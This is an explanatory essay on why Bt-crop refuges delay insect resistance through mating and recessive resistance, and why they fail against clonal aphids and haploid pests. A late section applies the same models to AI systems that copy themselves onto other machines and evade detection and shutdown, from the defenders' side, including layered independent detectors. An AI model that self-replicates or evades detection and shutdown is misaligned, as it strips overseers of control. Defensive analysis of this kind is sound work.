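# Why refuge strategies rely on sexual recombination and recessive resistance, and whether they could work on copying AI lineages

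## How a Bt-crop refuge delays resistance

A refuge is land that a farmer leaves unprotected so that insects the poison would kill can live and breed there. The practice developed around Bt crops, which are maize, cotton and other plants that carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and therefore make their own insecticide. Farmers give up part of their land to the pest to keep the insecticide working on the rest. Mating accounts for much of the delay in resistance, because insects from the refuge pair with the rare insects that can survive on the crop, and most of their young die on it. Whether a similar strategy could delay resistance in a population that reproduces by copying, such as aphids or computer programs that install copies of themselves on new machines, depends on which parts of the genetics cause the delay.

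### Why pests adapt to Bt crops

Most Bt crops make Cry proteins. When a caterpillar eats the plant, the protein binds to receptors on the lining of its gut, pores open, the gut wall breaks down and the insect dies of blood poisoning (Andow 2008, *The Risk of Resistance Evolution in Insects to Transgenic Insecticidal Crops*). Each protein affects only a narrow range of species. Gould's *Sustaining the Efficacy of Bt Toxins*, written when the first of these crops had just reached American fields, described the toxin as harmless to people and to most beneficial insects.

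Organic farmers had sprayed Bt for decades before Bt crops were introduced. Sunlight destroyed the spray within about two days, so growers used it only in the weeks when pests were most numerous, and most of the insects in a region were never exposed to it. Gould calls those unexposed insects an "evolutionary buffer". A Bt crop removes this buffer because nearly every part of the plant contains the toxin all season. If every farmer in a district grows the crop, almost every insect faces the toxin, and the few that carry an inherited ability to survive it (resistance) leave nearly all the offspring.

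Bt maize grew from 1% of American maize acreage in 1996 to 82% in 2018, and Bt cotton from nearly 15% of cotton acreage to 85%, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. Cases of practical resistance, in which pests in the field have evolved enough resistance to make the crop work noticeably worse, rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020, according to the 2023 paper *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*. Andow points out that resistance would also make Bt sprays useless against the same pests for organic growers who still use them.

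### What the farmer plants

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers Bt crops as pesticides. Hurley explains in *Bacillus thuringiensis resistance management* that it holds them to stricter requirements than other pesticides, because the seed company must submit and carry out a plan for managing resistance. Under these plans, farmers sow a share P of the field with a non-Bt variety. For maize, P has been at least 20% in the Midwest and 50% in the South, where Bt cotton is also grown. Gould reports that cotton growers in the 1990s could choose between a 4% refuge left unsprayed and a 20% refuge that they could treat with other insecticides. The sprayed refuge had to be larger because the sprays were expected to kill about four fifths of the insects in it.

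Some farmers plant the refuge as a block next to the Bt field. Others buy bags in which the seed company has mixed ordinary seed, usually 5–10% of the total, with Bt seed. *Movement of Striacosta albicosta Larvae on Transgenic Bt and Non-Bt Maize*, a study of a caterpillar that attacks maize ears, reports that these mixes have existed since 2010. They remove the temptation to skip the refuge. Farmers are tempted because they bear the refuge's yield loss themselves, while the whole district benefits from slower resistance. A survey that Hurley cites found that 13% of Midwestern growers of Bt maize, and 23% of Southern ones, planted less refuge than the rules required.

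### Alleles, genotypes and random mating

An insect such as a moth carries two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Different versions of a gene are called alleles. Suppose that a single gene determines whether the toxin kills the insect, which Andow considers the usual case, and that this gene has a common allele S, for susceptible, and a rare allele R, for resistant. An insect is then SS, RS or RR. Insects with two matching alleles (SS or RR) are homozygotes, and RS insects are heterozygotes.

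Let q be the frequency of R, meaning its share of all copies of this gene in the population. If the insects mate at random, an egg gets R from its mother with probability q and from its father with probability q, so the eggs are RR, RS and SS in the Hardy-Weinberg proportions q², 2q(1 − q) and (1 − q)². Selection by the toxin changes these proportions in every generation, and Gryspeirt and Grégoire (2012), in *Effectiveness of the High Dose/Refuge Strategy for Managing Pest Resistance*, note that the next round of random mating restores them. Recombination makes this possible, because each offspring combines genetic material from two parents and inherits only one of the two R alleles an RR parent carries.

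Gould and Andow both illustrate the point with q = 0.001. One insect in a million is then RR, about two in a thousand are RS, and 999 of every 1,000 R alleles are in RS insects. The figure is plausible for a real pest. Hurley uses an estimate of 0.0011 for the European corn borer, a moth whose larvae tunnel into maize stalks, although the estimate's standard deviation is just as large. By Andow's figures, a 50-hectare field of ordinary maize can hold between 300,000 and 15 million borers, so at q = 0.001 it contains between zero and about 15 RR insects.

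What happens to the RS insects therefore decides nearly everything. Resistance is dominant if they survive the toxin as well as RR insects do, and recessive if they die like SS insects. Gould compares the two on a landscape with no refuge, where the toxin leaves alive 1% of the insects it works on. With dominant resistance, q jumps from 0.001 to about 0.08 in a single generation. With recessive resistance it reaches 0.0011. (Gould rounds this to 0.002, which is more than his own figures give.)

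How dominant resistance is depends partly on how much toxin the plant makes. Gryspeirt and Grégoire cite measurements on the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, in which the same resistance was about halfway between dominant and recessive at a concentration that killed half the susceptible larvae, and completely recessive at one that killed them all. The strategy therefore combines the refuge with a high dose, meaning enough toxin to kill RS insects too, which makes resistance recessive in effect. In 1998 the EPA's scientific advisers defined a high dose as 25 times the amount that kills 99% of SS insects. Andow considers the evidence for that number weak. He prefers to define a high dose as one that kills more than 95% of RS insects, which researchers can check only after they have found resistant insects and bred from them. By his definition, whether a dose is high depends on the pest as well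 as the plant. Two common types of Bt maize appear to deliver a high dose to the European corn borer and a low one to the corn earworm.

### One resistant survivor

Suppose there are ten million eggs, q = 0.001, the refuge is 10%, and the high dose works perfectly. Of these eggs, 10 are RR, about 20,000 are RS, and the rest are SS. Nine million are on the Bt crop, where the toxin kills all the SS larvae and all of the roughly 18,000 RS larvae, and 9 RR insects grow up. The one million eggs in the refuge all survive, including 1 RR and about 2,000 RS.

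An RR moth now emerges from the Bt field and looks for a mate among about a million other adults, nearly all of them from the refuge. Its partner has a 99.8% chance of being SS, in which case all of their young are RS, because each gets an R from one parent and an S from the other. Nine tenths of those young hatch on the Bt crop and die there. The parent survived because it carried two R alleles, but it could pass only one to each offspring.

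The survivors carry 2,018 R alleles out of about two million, so q has risen from 0.001 to 0.001009. The toxin kills RS and SS larvae at the same rate, so their deaths do not change the frequency of R, while the higher survival of RR larvae raises it. A 2024 review of corn borer biology, *Critical Facets of European Corn Borer Adult Movement Ecology*, describes the death of RS offspring as purging the resistance allele from the population, but these deaths remove copies of R without lowering its frequency. If resistance does not reduce its carrier's fitness, a refuge can slow the rise in R but cannot reverse it.

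### Where the idea came from

The reasoning behind the strategy is older than genetic engineering. *Population Biology of Pesticide Resistance*, a chapter in a 1986 US National Research Council volume, traces it to two studies. Davidson and Pollard found in 1958 that higher doses of the insecticide lindane would kill heterozygotes, and pointed out that this should slow resistance. MacDonald observed in 1959 that recessive resistance would develop more slowly. *Comparing the refuge strategy for managing the evolution of insect resistance* (Crowder and Carrière, 2009) credits a "seminal paper" by Comins in 1977 with adding refuges to this reasoning. Comins showed that insects carrying genes between untreated refuges and treated fields could delay resistance.

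For almost twenty years the idea was not put into practice. The 1986 chapter records no case in which anyone had adopted a high-dose regime on the strength of population genetics alone. Andow's economic explanation is that growers who spray only when pests reach a damaging level have little reason to leave part of a field unsprayed. Growers choosing seed in spring, however, can set aside a corner where losses are likely to be small, and Bt crops made pest control a decision taken at planting. Gould (1994), in *Potential and problems with high-dose strategies for pesticidal engineered crops*, reported that in models very high toxin levels could slow adaptation "to a crawl", provided that the pest and the farming system met a list of assumptions. His 1998 review drew the theory together, and Crowder and Carrière cite it for most of the standard account.

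### How fast resistance comes

The ten-million-egg example turns into a general rule with a few lines of algebra. Fitness here means the chance of surviving, averaged over the whole landscape. An SS or RS egg survives only if it lands in the refuge, so its fitness is P. An RR egg survives anywhere, so its fitness is 1. Weight the Hardy-Weinberg proportions by these fitnesses, count the R alleles among the survivors, and the frequency in the next generation is

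q′ = [q² + q(1 − q)P] / [P + q²(1 − P)].

Subtracting q gives the change per generation:

Δq = q²(1 − q)(1 − P) / [P + q²(1 − P)].

While q is small, 1 − q is close to 1 and the q² term in the denominator hardly matters next to P. What remains is

Δq ≈ q² × (1 − P)/P.

One factor of q in the square comes from a rare allele having few copies to multiply. The second comes from an R allele gaining from the crop only if the insect's other allele is also R, which has probability q under random mating.

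To get a time from this, follow 1/q instead of q. If q grows by q² × (1 − P)/P, then 1/q shrinks by about (1 − P)/P, the same amount in every generation. With a 10% refuge that amount is 9. Starting from q = 0.001, 1/q has to come down from 1,000 to nearly nothing, and it does so in about 111 generations. In general

generations to resistance ≈ (1/q) × P/(1 − P).

The European corn borer has two generations a year across much of the American Corn Belt, so 111 generations would be some 55 years.

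| Refuge share P | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 53 | 526 |
| 10% | 11 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 20% | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

These are all approximations for small q, and they slightly underestimate the number of generations because the formula treats growth that happens in steps as continuous. In Crowder and Carrière's simulations with a 10% refuge and q = 0.001, it took 118 generations for half the insects to become resistant.

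The rise is also very uneven. With a 10% refuge, q takes about 56 generations to double from 0.001 to 0.002, and about 100 to reach 0.01, at which point one insect in 10,000 is RR. The rest of the rise takes another ten to fifteen generations. A grower would see nothing wrong for most of the half-century and then lose the crop's protection within a few seasons.

### What each assumption contributes

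The calculation assumes that resistance is recessive, R alleles are rare, the refuge produces many insects, and mating is random. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

The refuge strategy is most sensitive to how recessive resistance is. Let h be the share of RS insects that survive on the crop. With a refuge share of P, the resistance allele's frequency q then rises by roughly q × (q + h) × (1 − P)/P per generation. This makes h matter more than q once it is larger, and at q = 0.001 the survival of one RS insect in a thousand doubles the speed. Andow's definition of a high dose allows up to 5% of RS insects to survive. At that limit, with a 10% refuge, resistance takes over in about 14 generations instead of 111. Hurley estimates that 2.6% of RS European corn borer larvae survive on Bt maize, again with wide uncertainty. Taken at face value, with his starting frequency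 and a 20% refuge, that estimate shortens the time from about 230 generations to fewer than 40. In Crowder and Carrière's simulations, resistance evolves in 3 generations if it is fully dominant.

How recessive resistance is varies considerably among pests. In a 2024 experiment, *Inheritance and Fitness Cost of Laboratory-Selected Resistance to Cry1Ab in Hyphantria cunea*, resistance was completely recessive in a laboratory strain of the fall webworm, a leaf-eating caterpillar. In the western corn rootworm, a beetle, the 2023 study *Inheritance and Fitness Costs of Laboratory-Selected Resistance to Gpp34/Tpp35Ab1 Corn* measured a dominance (h) of 0.36, and resistance to that Bt maize had appeared in several field populations within eight years of its release. The way a refuge is planted can also make resistance less recessive. If a farmer mixes Bt and ordinary seed, larvae crawl from plant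 to plant. An RS larva may take a few bites of a Bt plant, then move to an ordinary one and recover, or it may grow up on an ordinary plant and reach a Bt plant when it is too large for the toxin to kill. Either way it is in effect resistant, which is why Andow advises against seed mixtures for nearly all pests of Bt crops.

The time resistance takes to evolve is inversely proportional to the starting frequency of R. If q starts at 0.01 instead of 0.001, RR insects are a hundred times as common, and the formula gives 11 generations (16 in the simulations) instead of 111. Andow repeats the usual requirement that q be below 0.001 and adds that lower is better. But q may no longer be that low for a toxin that has been in the fields for years. Gryspeirt and Grégoire built their model for this situation, in which a seed company combines an old toxin with a second one in a new variety.

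A refuge has to produce insects, and its acreage is only a guide to how many. Cotton growers, for example, have the option of a refuge they can spray. With q = 0.001, a 20% refuge delays resistance for 250 generations if nobody sprays it, but for only 50 if sprays kill four fifths of its insects. Without any refuge, a crop that killed every SS and RS larva would leave only RR survivors, and the whole next generation would be resistant. Real crops don't kill every susceptible larva. If Gould's 1% survival replaces P, resistance arrives in about 10 generations, so a high dose is not enough on its own, as the EPA's advisers also concluded in 1998. In Gould's example, a 10% refuge cuts the fitness advantage of RR insects from a hundredfold to a little over ninefold.

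The advisers' rule of thumb is that the refuge should produce at least 500 insects for every resistant one that emerges from the crop. In the ten-million-egg example, the ratio is over 100,000 to one, and it falls to 500 to one only when q reaches about 0.015, after most of the delay has passed.

The refuge strategy also relies on random mating. Gould warns that if the refuge is too far from the Bt field, RR insects will mate with one another. If they always did, all their offspring would be RR, and the nine tenths that hatched on the crop would survive. The RR group would then grow ninefold in each generation relative to the rest of the population, going from one in a million to a majority in seven generations. Even partial mixing can prevent this. If only some RR survivors find RR mates, the group can sustain its own growth only when that share exceeds P/(1 − P), where P is the refuge fraction.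 For a 10% refuge, the threshold is one in nine. Below it, mating among relatives speeds up resistance without causing runaway growth. Andow also concludes that partial mixing can be enough, because so few adults emerge from a Bt field that less than 5% of the refuge's adults can provide enough mates.

On these grounds he ranks mating last among the ways the strategy works. In his account, the largest effect is that a refuge keeps many S alleles away from the toxin. The next largest comes from the high dose, which removes the advantage of RS over SS insects. Cross-field mating contributes less, by slowing the formation of RR young. He objects to the common description of the refuge as "diluting" R alleles because it leaves out the two larger effects. The ranking is a sensible guide for farmers, since a little more mixing gains little in a population that already mixes well. But the strategy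 still needs mating. The high dose protects the crop only because R alleles are in RS insects, and mating across fields puts them back there in every generation. Without that mating, a line of RR insects would produce no heterozygotes for the toxin to kill, and the time to resistance would lose the factor 1/q, which is a thousand at the usual starting frequency.

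## The case that a refuge fails on lineages that copy themselves

The peach-potato aphid, a pest of many British crops, does not mate in the United Kingdom. Females reproduce by parthenogenesis, giving birth to daughters that are genetic copies of themselves. An aphid still has two copies of each gene and can be SS, RS or RR. An RR mother passes on both of her R alleles, so all her daughters are RR. A refuge keeps susceptible aphids alive nearby, but without mating they cannot introduce an S allele into her line.

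### How fast a resistant clone takes over

Let f be the share of the population that is resistant. As in the insect example, suppose that the toxin kills every susceptible individual outside the refuge, that resistant ones survive everywhere, and that resistance costs them nothing. The resistant share in the next generation is then

f′ = f / [f + (1 − f)P].

The pattern is easier to see in the ratio of resistant to susceptible individuals, f/(1 − f). All the resistant individuals survive and a fraction P of the susceptible ones do, so this ratio grows by a factor of 1/P in every generation, which is ten with a 10% refuge and two with a 50% refuge. Resistant individuals make up half the population when the ratio reaches 1. For a small starting share f, that takes

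generations to resistance ≈ ln(1/f) / ln(1/P),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose ten million young aphids have the same genes as the ten million insect eggs, so that 10 of them are RR, and the refuge is again 10%. All 10 RR aphids survive, along with about a million susceptible ones. If the survivors multiply back to ten million, about 100 are RR. The next two generations have about 1,000 and 10,000, and after six generations half the aphids are RR. The mating moths took more than a hundred generations to reach that point from the same start.

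The delay also depends differently on the starting frequency in the two formulas. Making R ten times rarer multiplies the delay by ten in mating insects. In clones the delay depends on the logarithm of the frequency, so the same change adds only one generation with a 10% refuge and a little over three with a 50% refuge. Raising the refuge from 10% to 50% of the land multiplies the delay by nine in mating insects but by only a little over three in clones. Growers would have to leave about 89% of the land unprotected for resistance to take as long to spread in an aphid as it does in a moth with a 10% refuge.

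### Crowder and Carrière's comparison

Crowder and Carrière built their models because seed companies and researchers were starting to aim engineered crops at pests that reproduce differently from moths. Field trials in China and India, for example, were testing cotton that makes a snowdrop protein against the cotton aphid. Crowder and Carrière compared three modes of reproduction. Diploid pests, such as moths and beetles, mate, and both sexes have two copies of each gene. Haplodiploid pests, which include mites, thrips and whiteflies, also mate, but their males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one copy. Parthenogenetic pests, such as aphids, have two copies and do not mate.

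A single gene with alleles R and S controls resistance in all three models. In each generation the insects mate at random (except the aphids, which don't mate), females lay their eggs at random across crop and refuge, and the toxin acts. On the crop, SS insects always die and RR insects always live. In the basic runs every genotype does equally well in the refuge. The output is the number of generations until half the individuals are resistant. The authors put the parameters of three earlier studies into the diploid and haplodiploid models and reproduced the published results exactly. They knew of no published model of parthenogenetic pests to check their parthenogenetic model against.

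The table gives their results for a starting frequency of q = 0.001, with the two approximate formulas alongside.

| Generations until half are resistant | 10% refuge | 30% refuge | 50% refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recessive, diploid: simulation | 118 | 438 | over 1,000 |
| Recessive, diploid: (1/q) × P/(1 − P) | 111 | 429 | 1,000 |
| Recessive, haplodiploid: simulation | 7 | 14 | 25 |
| Recessive, parthenogenetic: simulation | 6 | 12 | 20 |
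| Recessive, parthenogenetic: ln(1/f)/ln(1/P), with f = q² | 6.0 | 11.5 | 19.9 |
| Dominant, diploid: simulation | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Dominant, haplodiploid: simulation | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Dominant, parthenogenetic: simulation | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The formula for mating insects again gives slightly low results. The clone formula, rounded up to a whole generation, matches the simulation if the RR clones start at a share of q², or one in a million. Random mating would have produced that share, so the simulated aphids start as if their ancestors had mated until the crop arrived. The clone formula also reproduces the clone results for q = 0.01, which are 4, 8 and 14 generations, compared with 16, 49 and 109 for diploids. For dominant resistance, the starting share must include RS clones, about two in a thousand, and the formula then gives 3, 6 and 9 generations.

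Assuming that RR aphids start at a frequency of q² favours the refuge. If one aphid in a thousand were already RR, the times would halve to 3, 6 and 10 generations, because the logarithm of q² is twice the logarithm of q. So recessiveness does delay resistance in clones somewhat, because only RR clones can survive and they are rarer at first than RS clones. But the delay happens only once, whereas in mating insects random pairing splits up RR pairs again in every generation.

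When resistance is dominant, the way a pest reproduces makes almost no difference. Mating still puts R alleles into RS insects, but those insects survive the toxin, so the mating pest loses its advantage of more than a hundred generations. With a 10% refuge, resistance takes 6 generations to spread if it is recessive but the pest doesn't mate, 3 if the pest mates but resistance is dominant, and 118 if resistance is recessive and the pest mates.

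A refuge delays resistance in haplodiploid pests barely longer than in aphids, even though haplodiploid pests mate at random and resistance is recessive in their females. A male with an R allele has no second allele to mask it, so he survives on the crop. Resistant males start at a frequency of q, which makes them a thousand times as common as RR females when q is 0.001. Since males carry a third of the gene pool, the paper's equation implies that a rare R allele grows by a factor of about (2 + 1/P)/3 per generation, or fourfold with a 10% refuge. The delay seen in diploids therefore requires mating between refuge and crop insects, a susceptible second allele in nearly every insect that carries R, and a dose high enough to kill those insects.

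Crowder and Carrière concluded that the standard refuge strategy on its own does not considerably delay resistance in haplodiploid or parthenogenetic pests, although they found exceptions when resistance is costly or incomplete. The parthenogenetic pests they modeled never mate, but many real aphids occasionally do. They noted that resistance evolves more slowly in those species when mating is more frequent.

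### Earlier doubts

Denholm and colleagues, whom Crowder and Carrière cite, had already suggested in a 1998 paper on managing resistance in the whitefly that refuges would be ineffective against pests that are not diploid. Rausher argued in a 2001 review, *Co-evolution and plant resistance to natural enemies*, that the strategy depends on random mating, and that in aphids and other diploid pests with much asexual reproduction, a rare RR mutant can multiply quickly on the crop. Viruses, bacteria and some fungi are haploid, meaning that they have a single copy of each gene, so they have no heterozygotes. Rausher therefore considered recessive resistance impossible in them by definition.

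Without heterozygotes, he wrote, a refuge can slow resistance only by narrowing the gap in fitness between resistant and susceptible types. To measure this effect, he modelled a haploid pest with one resistant individual in 10,000. When resistance had no cost, resistant individuals made up half the population after 3, 8 and 14 generations with refuges of 10%, 30% and 50%. The clone formula gives 4, 8 and 14. The results match those for Crowder and Carrière's aphids at q = 0.01 because both models reduce to the same equation, so the match should not count as independent confirmation.

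Rausher then compared these refuges with what farmers would accept. He wrote that growers will typically not plant refuges larger than 10%, and he expected haploid pests to evolve substantial resistance within a few years at that size. With the 4% refuge then allowed for cotton and his starting frequency, the formula gives three generations.

### What later models of asexual pests found

These models treat a toxin as either killing an insect or not, but Helps, Paveley and van den Bosch (2017) varied the dose in *Identifying circumstances under which high insecticide dose increases or decreases resistance selection*. They modelled sprayed insecticides, which typically kill about 90% of the pest at full dose, and followed an insect population over many seasons. A single gene controlled resistance, and the insects reproduced sexually, asexually or as haplodiploids. The high-dose argument, they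 wrote, "does not apply to clonal species", because the few RR individuals have RR offspring and a large advantage wherever farmers spray. They were surprised that this was not recognised in the literature on managing resistance, although Rausher had made the point sixteen years earlier.

The results of these simulations depended heavily on movement from unsprayed land. When the daily inflow of insects from an untreated population was 1%, with none going back, a full dose could keep resistance rare in mating diploids if resistance was recessive, but it never did so in clones. At 10% a day, a full dose kept resistance rare under all three modes of reproduction. Helps and colleagues therefore concluded that sexual reproduction is not necessary for keeping resistance rare. Without any inflow, a mating population became resistant at every dose.

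This result is the most serious objection to the claim that a refuge can do nothing without mating, but it requires a large inflow of susceptible clones from elsewhere. After a countermeasure kills some of the susceptible clones in a field, the resistant share falls below its earlier level only if the susceptible newcomers outnumber the clones killed. If the countermeasure kills 90% of the population each generation, newcomers equal to more than 90% of the original population must arrive each generation. This also helps explain why halving the dose left the simulated populations susceptible more often than it made them resistant, because fewer newcomers are needed when fewer clones die.

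The source of the newcomers must also remain susceptible. When Helps and colleagues let insects move back to the untreated land at the same rate, resistance rose in both places, whatever the dose and the mode of reproduction. An ordinary refuge has this problem because it is next to the crop, and resistant aphids can settle on it as easily as susceptible ones. Helps and colleagues also fitted the model to three real pests: the peach-potato aphid, the pollen beetle (which mates) and the western flower thrips (which is haplodiploid). Resistance increased in all three at every dose they tried.

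Mating had a larger effect on how best to use two insecticides. Helps, Paveley and colleagues (2020), in *Determinants of optimal insecticide resistance management strategies*, compared using one insecticide until it failed and then the other, alternating the two each year, mixing them at full dose, and mixing them at half dose. They measured each strategy by the number of years until a spray killed less than half of the insects it targeted. In 10,000 simulated combinations of pest and insecticide, whether the pest reproduced sexually influenced which strategy lasted longest more than any other trait did. Using one insecticide until it failed and then the other was best in 51% of the asexual cases that they could rank, but in only 1.7% of the sexual ones, where mixtures were nearly always best.

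Their explanation is that recombination keeps separating the two kinds of resistance. An insect that resists only one insecticide dies from the other. If an insect that resists both mates with an ordinary one, many of its descendants will lack one of the two protections. In a clone the protections stay together, and a full-dose mixture exposes the population to twice as much insecticide, so the doubly resistant clones spread faster. The tables in *Supplementary Information 3* are consistent with this. For a typical pest, a full-dose mixture lasted 9 years against the asexual version and 20 against the sexual version, while using the insecticides in sequence lasted 11 years against both.

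In the same tables, the full-dose mixture lasted only 8 years against the sexual pest and 6 against the asexual one when there was no outside population of untreated insects, so most of the benefit of mating depended on susceptible partners arriving from elsewhere. When resistance was more recessive, with a dominance of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the mixture lasted longer against the asexual pest (38 years) than against the sexual one (30 years). This is probably the same one-off delay as in Crowder and Carrière's aphids, because clones that can survive both insecticides are then much rarer at the start. Helps and colleagues stress that no experiment has validated their results.

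All these models also assume that some individuals are already resistant when the countermeasure begins. *Delaying quantitative resistance to pesticides and antibiotics* modelled a case in which every individual starts with the same poorly adapted genotype and resistance builds up gradually. In its model, resistance evolved much more slowly in clones than in mating populations. A likely reason is that mating can combine improvements that arose in different individuals, whereas a clone has to acquire them one after another. Clones therefore become resistant faster when a ready-made trait is already present at low frequency, but the reverse may be true when the population has to build the trait from many small changes.

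### From genes to AI copies

An AI system that installs copies of itself on other machines is closer to Rausher's haploid pests than to an aphid. Nobody seems to have proposed or tested a refuge for AI systems, so this comparison and the conclusions about AI that follow from it are inferences from the biology.

A copy has one parent and inherits that parent's weights (the numerical settings that training produces), code, instructions and memory. If a change in any of these lets the parent escape detection, the copy can escape too. Even an aphid has two versions of each gene, so an S allele can mask an R allele, but a copied system has no second version from another parent that could make it detectable again, unless someone merges two models. The table shows how the genetic terms carry over, and every entry in its last column is an inference.

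| Term | In a mating insect | In a copying AI lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Two | One |
| Resistance allele | One version of a gene, which the insect may carry once or twice | A change in weights, code, instructions or memory, which a copy has or lacks |
| Genotypes | SS, RS and RR | Susceptible and resistant |
| Recessive resistance | RS insects die like SS ones | No direct counterpart |
| High dose | Enough toxin to kill RS insects | A more thorough search, which finds more copies but has no RS class to act on |
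| Refuge | Land without the toxin | Machines on which nobody looks for the copies or shuts them down |
| Generation | From egg to egg | One round of detection and shutdown, after which the survivors copy themselves again |

Suppose that 100,000 copies are running and 100 of them (f = 0.001) can evade detection. The defenders leave 10% of the machines alone and shut down every detectable copy on the rest. The 100 resistant copies survive, along with 9,990 susceptible ones. When the survivors have multiplied back to 100,000, about 990 are resistant. That number rises to about 9,100 after a second round and to half of all copies after a third. Resistant copies take 6 rounds to reach half the population with a 30% refuge, and 10 rounds with a 50% refuge.

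A refuge delays resistance only slightly in copying lineages. If the defenders searched every machine and missed 1% of the susceptible copies, the resistant ones would take over in two rounds. Leaving a tenth of all machines unsearched adds about one round. In moth populations, resistance takes over in about 10 generations without a refuge and about 111 with one.

The arithmetic holds for any population in which offspring have one parent and inherit resistance intact. Applying it to AI systems requires more assumptions. The safest is that copies inherit the change, since software can duplicate a file exactly. It is less certain that resistant copies multiply as fast as the others, because whatever hides them might also slow them down. The example also assumes that defenders catch every susceptible copy outside the refuge, and that resistant copies reach the unsearched machines as easily as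 susceptible ones do. The starting share of one in a thousand is only an illustration. A round could be much shorter than an insect generation, so even ten rounds might pass quickly.

Defenders could imitate one part of recessive resistance by using two independent methods of detection, so that a copy has to evade both to survive. A copy that can evade only one would die, as an RS insect does despite carrying one R allele. If one copy in a thousand can evade each method, and the two abilities occur independently, one copy in a million can evade both. Refuges of 10%, 30% and 50% would then last 6, 12 and 20 rounds, as they do for Crowder and Carrière's aphids. But a copy that can evade both methods passes both abilities to all of its descendants, whereas mating breaks up a moth's pair of R alleles.

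Rausher made a similar suggestion for crops facing haploid pathogens. He proposed giving a plant five or six receptors, each recognising a different molecule of the pathogen, so that a pathogen would need five or six mutations at once to escape. This protection comes from the rarity of the combination and does not require mating, so it would carry over to copying systems more readily than a refuge would, if defenders could find truly independent detection methods. Adding a refuge could weaken the protection, because the copies left running on unsearched machines would keep multiplying and changing, and each would be another chance for the missing changes to arise.

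## The case that costs and competition let a refuge work without mating

The resistant clones considered so far did as well as their susceptible relatives where there was no toxin, but many real resistant insects do worse. Bt resistance usually comes from a mutation that damages the receptor the toxin binds to, and this damage can make an insect grow more slowly or lay fewer eggs on ordinary plants. The fitness cost of resistance, written c, is the share of survival or reproduction that the insect loses on those plants. If there is a cost, resistant insects fall behind susceptible ones in the refuge. *Fitness Cost of Resistance to Bt Cotton Linked with Increased Gossypol Content*, a study of the pink bollworm, counts this as a second way refuges delay resistance, besides supplying mates. This effect does not depend on mating, so it could also work on clones.

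### How large the refuge must be

Suppose again that the toxin kills every susceptible individual outside the refuge. A susceptible clone's average fitness is then P, the refuge's share of the land. A resistant clone has a fitness of 1 − c in the refuge and w on the crop, where w = 1 means that the toxin does it no harm. Resistant insects often survive less well on the Bt crop than on ordinary plants, which entomologists call incomplete resistance, and w is then below 1. Averaged over the landscape, the resistant clone's fitness is P(1 − c) + (1 − P)w. It loses ground when this is less than P, which simplifies to

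cP > w(1 − P).

The left side is the fitness a resistant clone loses in the refuge, and the right side is what it gains on the crop. Solving for the refuge share gives P > w/(w + c). With full resistance (w = 1) this becomes P > 1/(1 + c), the condition that Crowder and Carrière published. A fitness cost of 0.5 then requires a refuge of about 67%. Even if resistant clones could not reproduce at all without the toxin (c = 1), the refuge would have to cover more than half the land. The requirement is lower if the cost also applies on the crop, so that w = 1 − c. The condition then becomes P > 1 − c, and a cost of 0.5 requires just over half the land. The inequality doesn't depend on paired genes, so by inference it would also hold for copied software if evading detection slowed a copy down.

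Crowder and Carrière found that the same condition applies to mating insects when both resistance and its cost are recessive. Mating then changes how fast resistance spreads, but not how large a refuge has to be to reverse it. If RS insects also bear the cost, mating insects need a much smaller refuge than clones do. In a mating population, nearly all R alleles are in RS insects, which die on the crop and do worse in the refuge. With q = 0.001 and a cost of 0.1, the paper's equation implies that a refuge of about 1% is enough to reverse resistance. Clones still need a refuge of 91%, because RR clones produce only RR offspring.

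A refuge that is too small to reverse resistance can still slow it. The ratio of resistant to susceptible clones is multiplied in each generation by

1 − c + w(1 − P)/P,

which takes the place of 1/P in the earlier formula for the time to resistance in clones. Crowder and Carrière simulated clones with recessive resistance and various values of c and w. The table gives the number of generations until half the clones were resistant.

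| Fitness on the crop (w) | Refuge | No cost | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 22 | 24 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 66 | 111 | never |
| 0.1 | 50% | 145 | share stays constant | never |
| 0.5 | 10% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 18 | 20 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 35 | 42 | 76 |

With a starting share f of one in a million, the formula's results, rounded up to whole generations, match all 18 entries. At w = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the inequality gives a minimum refuge of 25%, so a 30% refuge prevents resistance. At c = 0.1, the minimum is 50%. A 30% refuge only delays resistance, to 111 generations, while a 50% refuge keeps the resistant share at its starting level.

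Incomplete resistance matters more than cost when the refuge is small. The formula multiplies w by (1 − P)/P, which is 9 with a 10% refuge, but subtracts the cost, c, only once. At w = 0.5 and a 10% refuge, raising c from 0 to 0.3 does not add a single generation.

The refuge did not prevent resistance from evolving in any run where resistance was dominant. Dominance let RS clones survive on the crop, and they had no fitness cost in the refuge because the simulated cost was recessive. Crowder and Carrière note that a refuge could still work against dominant resistance if RS clones also had a fitness cost.

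### What resistance costs real insects

Crowder and Carrière defended their parameter values with two averages from experiments. Among insects feeding on plants, resistance to Bt reduced survival by an average of 0.23, with individual results from −0.20 (resistant insects survived better) to 0.63. In seven pest species, resistant insects were on average 0.63 times as fit on the Bt crop as on the ordinary one, with a range from 0.11 to 1.5. With these averages as c and w, the inequality requires a refuge covering at least 73% of the land. The 0.63 is relative to resistant insects on ordinary plants, where resistance already lowers their survival. Correcting for this lowers w to about 0.49 and the minimum refuge to 68%. The simulated refuges that stopped resistance needed w = 0.1, slightly below the lowest value measured in any of the seven species.

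*Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023) updated both averages using 66 studies of nine pests, separating pests that had evolved practical resistance in the field from those that had not. The last three columns of the table use the formulas above to calculate what these figures imply for clones, starting from one resistant clone in a million.

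| Source of the figures | c | w | Refuge that reverses resistance | Generations with a 10% refuge | Generations with a 50% refuge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost, full resistance | 0 | 1 | none | 6 | 20 |
| Crowder and Carrière, averages | 0.23 | 0.63 | 73% | 8 | 42 |
| Carrière and Tabashnik, all pests | 0.20 | 0.62 | 76% | 8 | 40 |
| Carrière and Tabashnik, pests without practical resistance | 0.30 | 0.43 | 59% | 10 | 114 |
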